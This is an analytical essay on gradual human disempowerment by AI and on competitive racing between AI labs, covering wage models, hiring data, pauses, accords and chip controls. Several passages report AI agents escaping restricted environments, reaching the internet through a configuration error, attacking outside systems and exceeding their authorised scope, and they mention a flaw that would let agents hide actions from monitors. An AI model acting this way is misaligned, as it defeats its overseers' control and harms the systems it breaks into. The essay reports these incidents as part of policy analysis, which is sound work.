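When people lose influence in one area, losses in other areas can become harder to reverse. Companies that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying for rules that favour AI, and a government with AI surveillance could stop protests before they start. A milder outcome of losing influence is that people are richer than today but no longer decide what the economy produces. A worse one is that AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

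### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare an economy where AI does most of the work to countries that live on oil revenue. A government that gets its money from oil has less reason to educate its people, or listen to them, than one that depends on taxing their wages. A government that got most of its money from AI would be in a similar position.

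The comparison relies on the "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse in the long run. The economist Paul Krugman calls this idea familiar but controversial. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the United States and Canada remained democratic while revenue from natural resources helped them industrialise. They suggest that the political form of the curse may exist only in certain times or places. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one since.

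Strong institutions can therefore survive this kind of income if they exist before it arrives, which is encouraging for today's democracies. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as soldiers, police officers and judges. AI might do those jobs too, so it could be a harder test for institutions than oil.

### Wages when AI can do every job

People could lose influence without losing pay. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with continually growing computing power and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that computers can do all economically valuable work. Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

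In his model, some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and delivering goods are likely examples. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, is supplementary, so growth can continue without more of it. Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but people may remain the only ones doing some supplementary work.

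A person who does the same work as a computer then adds to output only by freeing computing power for something else. If all work is a bottleneck, the economy's output is

output = A × (Q + H)

Let Q be the economy's computing power, H the computing power needed to replicate everyone's work, and A the output from one more unit of computing power. A worker's wage is A times the computing power needed to replace her. An employer wouldn't pay more, because renting that computing power would be cheaper. If it offered less, a competitor would hire her. People who do supplementary work that computers don't do earn less than it would cost to replace them with computing power, because otherwise employers would automate their jobs.

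Suppose that a unit of computing power produces $5,000 a year and that replacing one worker takes ten units. Each worker then earns $50,000. In an economy with 100 workers, this is what happens as computing power grows:

| Units of computing power | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | $5 million | 50% |
| 9,000 | $50 million | $5 million | 10% |
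| 99,000 | $500 million | $5 million | 1% |

Computers can expand every kind of bottleneck work at once, so each new unit of computing power still adds $5,000. Because extra computing power stays useful, wages don't fall. But computing power keeps growing while the number of workers doesn't, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

It could take a long time to build enough computing power for AI to replace everyone's work. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. If replacing a person took as much computing power as a brain has, replacing eight billion people would take at least 8,000 times today's total. Reaching that level would take about 35 years if computing power grew as fast as it did from 1980 to 2007, and in Restrepo's model labour's share of income could stay above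 half until then. But computing power has grown faster since 2007, and AI may need much less of it than a brain does to do the same work, so it could take far less time.

Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If a representative 1% of workers left to form an economy without AI, they would produce as much as they did before AGI, and the main economy would lose output equal to their current wages. If those wages were lower than what the workers could produce on their own, their leaving would raise total output. That can't happen in a competitive economy, which already uses its workers as productively as possible.

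This argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land and energy are scarce too, the workers who leave have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that wages and income from land would still rise in total. But that total could rise even if people who rent their homes and own no land became worse off.

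Some workers can also lose even when total wages rise. A bookkeeper might earn $60 an hour because computers can't yet do the hardest part of her job. If a new program can do everything she does in an hour with $20 of computing power, her wage falls to $20 an hour as soon as employers adopt it. Restrepo expects sudden losses like this if computing power is plentiful and automation depends on better software. If computing power is scarce, workers have more time to adjust.

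The model also shows how people could keep their pay but lose their bargaining power. Today a general strike would stop almost all production, because machines can't run without people. In the last row of the table, a strike by every worker would reduce output by only 1%. Restrepo's title refers to the idea that we wouldn't be missed with AGI, whereas the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today.

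### What has happened to jobs so far

AI has not yet replaced workers on anything like this scale. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job losses in payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, employment grew about 4% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, compared with 6% overall.

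Young workers in exposed occupations did much worse. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay changed little. The declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks.

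This fits a prediction in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI will replace companies' employees from the most junior up, starting with a freeze on entry-level hiring. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

However, Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think the main cause of the fall in junior hiring may be remote work, which makes it harder to supervise and train beginners. The occupations most exposed to AI also tend to be the easiest to do from home. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they tested the two explanations separately, each predicted a similar fall in the share of new hires who were junior. When they tested both together,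 remote work still predicted the fall, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also supports their explanation, as *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out, because the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. That paper also suggests the two causes may be connected, because remote work put routine office tasks into a form that a machine could read.

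Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that controlling for remote work barely changed the gap in their payroll data. They think their results differ from Lambert and Schindler's because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts instead. Controlling for education mattered more and cut one estimate of the gap from 18% to 9%. With controls for education, remote work and interest rates together, one estimate fell to about 5% and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But education may be part of how AI affects jobs, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks.

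The payroll data may also exaggerate the national trend. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between young people in the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large government survey.

Unemployment among young American graduates has risen since 2019, but AI isn't clearly the cause of that either. The rise began before generative AI was in wide use, and Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate that remote work explains 64% of it. Companies also seem slow to replace people even when their staff use AI. Nearly half of American workers have adopted it, yet a Danish study that linked surveys of AI use to employment records found little effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

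AI has probably reduced junior hiring somewhat, since the gap kept widening through mid-2026 and is largest where people use AI to automate tasks. The size of the reduction is uncertain. The cause matters for policy because better management could help companies train beginners who work from home, but it wouldn't restore jobs that AI does more cheaply. A long shortage of junior jobs could also reduce people's influence later, because fewer people would have the experience to supervise AI in twenty years.

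### Why people might keep their influence anyway

One objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would still own the companies and computers. Ownership would protect owners as long as the law upheld it, but it wouldn't help people who own very little. Owners could also lose control in practice, because an owner who often overruled her AI might lose business to one who didn't. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position.

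People would also still vote, which is a better reason for optimism. Retired people do little paid work, but they vote and receive generous government pensions, so influence doesn't always depend on being needed at work. However, retired people live among workers who expect to retire too, and human officials carry out what voters decide. If AI did the work of the army, the police and the civil service, elections would matter only as long as whoever controlled those systems accepted the results.

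Another objection is Salib and Goldstein's argument from comparative advantage. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor*, discuss whether the argument would hold even if people were as weak as ants compared with AI.

Restrepo's model supports the argument as far as wages are concerned, but it also explains why people couldn't keep an essential job to themselves. If only people delivered goods, the supply of deliveries would hold back the growing economy, and their price would rise until it was worth using computers for deliveries too. Comparative advantage could therefore give people an income even if AI could do nearly everything, but it wouldn't make them hard to replace.

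When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to others, which is somewhat reassuring. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may be able to do the new tasks as well. The precedent is useful only as long as there is important work that AI does badly.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) questions a different assumption, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. People might stop the process once they notice it. Promises made in November's elections to regulate data centres suggest that voters can still respond. But they may respond too late, especially if rising incomes make the loss of influence hard to see.

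### What could preserve people's influence

Spending caps and approval steps for individual agents would do little to help people keep their influence, because the agents are already doing what their owners want. More relevant measures would change who receives the income from AI, or keep people in jobs that give them power.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing revenue from AI progressively and using the money to support people and subsidise human work in important sectors. If AI made the economy as rich as in the last row of the table, even a low tax could support everyone. Computing power earns $495 million in that row, so a 10% tax on it would pay each of the 100 workers $495,000 a year, almost ten times their wage.

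But a tax could also slow growth. In Restrepo's model, long-run output grows only as fast as computing power, so a tax that discourages companies from building data centres reduces growth directly. Companies could also build them in another country. Computing power would be easier to measure than AI profits, but a tax on it would charge a hospital's medical research at the same rate as a casino's advertising.

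Kulveit and colleagues point out a political cost too. If people depend on payments from the government, the government gains power over them.

Public ownership might reduce that dependence. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns widely. But politicians could cut payments from a fund they control. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it. Shares that belonged to each citizen would be harder to take away. But if citizens could sell their shares, many would, and ownership might become concentrated again. The government would also have to buy the shares or take them from investors, who might then invest less. And a government that profited from AI companies, whether through taxes or shares, would have a reason to regulate them lightly.

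A law could also reserve certain tasks for people, at a cost that would depend on whether the work is a bottleneck. Restrepo lists judging court cases as possibly supplementary work, so the economy could probably keep growing with human judges. He lists policing and national security as likely bottlenecks, so keeping them fully human could become extremely expensive as the economy grew. Yet these are among the jobs where people most need to be able to refuse an order. Reserving the café's cup orders for people would save one or two jobs but do almost nothing for people's influence. The reserved jobs would also have to involve real decisions, because a judge who signs whatever an AI recommends does not act as a safeguard.

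Governments could limit concentration by blocking mergers or capping how much computing power one company may own. This would make it harder for a few people to dominate politics, but prices could rise if large data centres are cheaper to run. Limits could also speed up the loss of human control, because companies with many close competitors are under more pressure to delegate to AI. A monopoly can afford to keep human managers even if they cost more than AI.

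Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They want governments to start by measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

Workers have more power to demand a share of the income from AI while they can still strike and governments still need their taxes. That is a reason to act early, even though AI has eliminated few jobs so far. But heavy taxes now would slow a technology that may never replace most work. A legislature could deal with both concerns by passing a tax on computing power that takes effect only if labour's share of national income falls below a set level, such as 45%. The tax would cost almost nothing if AI left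 most jobs to people. AI companies would have years to lobby for its repeal, though, and would be richest just as it was about to take effect.

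## Whether limits hold when competitors do not share them

A tax on computing power would do little if companies could avoid it by building their data centres abroad. Limits on AI development have a similar weakness. A company that pauses to make its models safer may lose customers to one that doesn't, and someone else may develop the dangerous capability anyway.

### The race as a game

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The payoffs are made up, but they capture the problem.

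| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3 each | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | 1 each |

Like Salib and Goldstein's game between humans and AI, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, A and B each get 1 more by racing, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies' position in the same way.

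A penalty on racing can reverse the result. With a penalty of 2, racing is worth 2 if the other company slows down and −1 if it races too, while slowing down is still worth 3 and 0 in those cases. Any penalty above 1 is enough, because without a penalty a company gains only 1 by racing, whatever the other does.

The penalty works only if somebody can detect racing. A regulator that catches a quarter of the companies that race needs a penalty above 4, because a quarter of 4 is 1. False accusations also raise the required penalty. If the regulator catches half of the companies that race but also punishes a tenth of those that slow down, the penalty has to exceed 2.5 instead of 2.

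Companies might also restrain each other without a regulator, much as pricing programs learn to keep prices high. Suppose they choose every few months whether to race or slow down, and once one races, its rivals race from then on. A company that races first gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round, so slowing down is worthwhile if it values each round at more than a third of the one before. But the threat of retaliation works only if the company expects later rounds, and there would be none if the first company to build much more capable AI won permanently.

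If the payoff for racing alone were only 2.5, perhaps because customers avoid reckless companies, each company would slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tries to change the payoffs in this way. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. But thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices.

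### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has paused training more than once since its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August it stopped some frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

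In September a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company sent teams of agents against its own defences. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, so OpenAI had serious flaws to fix before training resumed on 1 October. Its competitor Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the pause.

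OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the decision probably delayed OpenAI's next flagship by about a month. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of what this cost it.

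Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations over the summer and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Halting evaluations also has a downside for safety, because developers use them to find out what a model can do.

These pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks without losing its place among the leaders, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop for longer. A company whose agents keep breaking into other people's systems has selfish reasons to stop and repair its defences, even if no rival does.

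### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed rules, used to commit the company to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

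The reasoning matches the game, in which a company that slows down alone gets nothing while its competitor races anyway. But the exception applies when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let companies and countries pause together.

Anthropic nevertheless held back its best model, Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld it from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic did this voluntarily, whereas Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 only under government pressure.

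On 30 November Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage when it learns from enormous amounts of data, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wants to protect its models' parameters better and improve alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to this work and is moving more than 100 others. Small-scale research continues, and Anthropic will delay pretraining further if it isn't satisfied by January.

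Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, and six weeks is only about a ninth of a year.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make its successors more capable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If a company produced a new generation every 120 days and each wait delayed the next generation by its full length, a 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 134 days, and a 75-day wait, the midpoint of Amodei's range, would stretch it to 195. The company would produce about 2.7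 generations a year with the shorter wait and 1.9 with the longer one, instead of 3. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the previous model.

It is hard to tell what the delay has cost. Anthropic had warned investors in October that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Yet Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the shares that day. Anthropic also kept selling its existing products, which limited the immediate loss of revenue.

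### Attempts to slow down together

In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They didn't ask for a slowdown now, as thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They apparently thought that an agreement made today would be unenforceable.

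Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against misuse but not against accidents inside the companies, where the July attack began.

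Governments were less receptive. Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of "negative forces", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That accusation has some basis, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China.

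Competition law is another obstacle. If rival companies agree to release fewer or weaker models, a court could treat that as an agreement to restrict output. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. A joint slowdown could also protect whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown. This is a good reason to have a government set the limits, but it doesn't reduce the danger the limits are meant to address.

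On 29 September, six technology executives and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method. Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI, so a company could comply with the accord and still race its competitors.

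The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't oblige either government to slow down.

| Attempt | What it commits anyone to | Who can check | What has happened since October |
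|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing | Nobody needs to | Amodei has proposed a compulsory waiting period |
| Amodei's September essay | Anthropic, and later OpenAI, to admit outside evaluators | The evaluators | Six METR employees have access at Anthropic; OpenAI has admitted METR and three other evaluators |
| White House accord | Six companies to four layers of oversight, with no legal force | Evaluators chosen by each company | Trump's task force has told companies to disclose incidents |
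| US–China dialogue | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents | Each government, mostly from what the other reports | The next exchange was due by November; neither government seems to have accepted a limit |

Evaluators are the main practical result so far. They don't penalise racing, but a penalty would need them.

### The open-weight lag

Even if every closed developer kept to a limit, open-weight models could provide the same capabilities later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best models. AISI puts the gap at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. If the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a model four months behind can handle tasks about half as long as the leader can, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a quarter as long.

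Suppose a closed model becomes able to break into hospital computers on 1 January, and the law keeps it off the market. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, an open-weight model will be able to do the same between 1 May and 1 August. The law gives hospitals that time to fix their software, provided they or their suppliers can use the restricted model to find the flaws. After that, a criminal can download the open-weight model and remove any refusals, while the law still stops honest customers from buying the closed one.

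A limit on training has a different effect. If closed developers stop for six months and open-weight developers continue at the same pace, the capability arrives on 1 May instead of 1 January. The six-month pause therefore delays the capability by only four months and leaves the open-weight developers two months ahead.

This assumes that open-weight developers don't need the closed ones. Some may rely on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If they can't progress without new closed models to copy, a six-month pause would delay everyone by six months. Anthropic wants governments to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, though it says it has never called for a ban on open-weight models, according to Willison. A crackdown would lengthen open models' lag only by as much as distillation shortens it, and nobody has published a good estimate of that.

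The lag is also an average. Someone who wants to write convincing scam emails may find last year's open-weight models good enough, in which case a rule on new closed models would not delay him.

### Whether limits are futile without a global agreement

The pessimistic view fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against nonproliferation. In their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the best, so restrictions can't gain much more time than that. Pessimists can add that neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow down, and that a slowdown would be expensive. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on optimism about AI.

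Optimists argue that limits could hold because few companies are at the frontier. A government could inspect all of them, and they depend on a small number of chip suppliers. A company or country cut off from new chips for breaking an agreement would probably lose much more than it gained by racing. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Thezvi supports them too, and thinks America's lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

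However, the government that would enforce these controls has been willing to allow sales. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent, according to licensing records reported by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the H200, which the administration had agreed to let it sell. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centres until Commerce banned this in November. After Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, Trump lobbied the board to take him back.

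Most of these failures resulted from decisions that a government could reverse, so they don't show that chip controls can't work. The pessimists are right that restrictions can't keep an existing capability scarce for long, but they are less convincing about the most expensive training runs, which require huge numbers of chips that are hard to replace. If the greatest danger comes from AI that rapidly improves itself, and building it takes the largest data centres, limits on a few companies could delay it even while older capabilities spread. Those limits wouldn't hold it back for long if developers learned to build it with much less computing power.

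### What outsiders can check now

A rule against releasing a model is easier to check than rules on training or internal use, because everyone can see what a company sells. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't confirm from public information that Anthropic delayed pretraining, because they never saw its original schedule. The company mentioned the delay in its prospectus in October, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. That makes the claim more credible, but outsiders still can't tell whether work continued under another name.

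Independent evaluators working inside an AI company could check whether it keeps to its limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees working at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and model design details. Anthropic is also working with the research group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

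Thezvi doubts that companies have delivered everything they promised, because they still have intellectual property to protect. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping its own separate policy, which suggests that a company's paperwork could easily differ from its practice. Anthropic can also end evaluators' access, so they would be much more useful for enforcement if a law guaranteed it.

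In a pilot review, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found problems that OpenAI had missed, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

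Checks on chips are at an earlier stage. Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. This could expose smuggling, but a chip's location doesn't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Enforcing a limit on training would therefore also require inspectors with access to the companies' records.

No comparable inspectors are known to work inside Chinese AI companies. The United States could require evaluators at its own companies without China's consent, and might do so first to show that inspections can be done without exposing trade secrets. But under an agreement to limit training in both countries, each government would have to let outsiders examine some of its most sensitive computers, a much larger concession than agreeing to report accidents.
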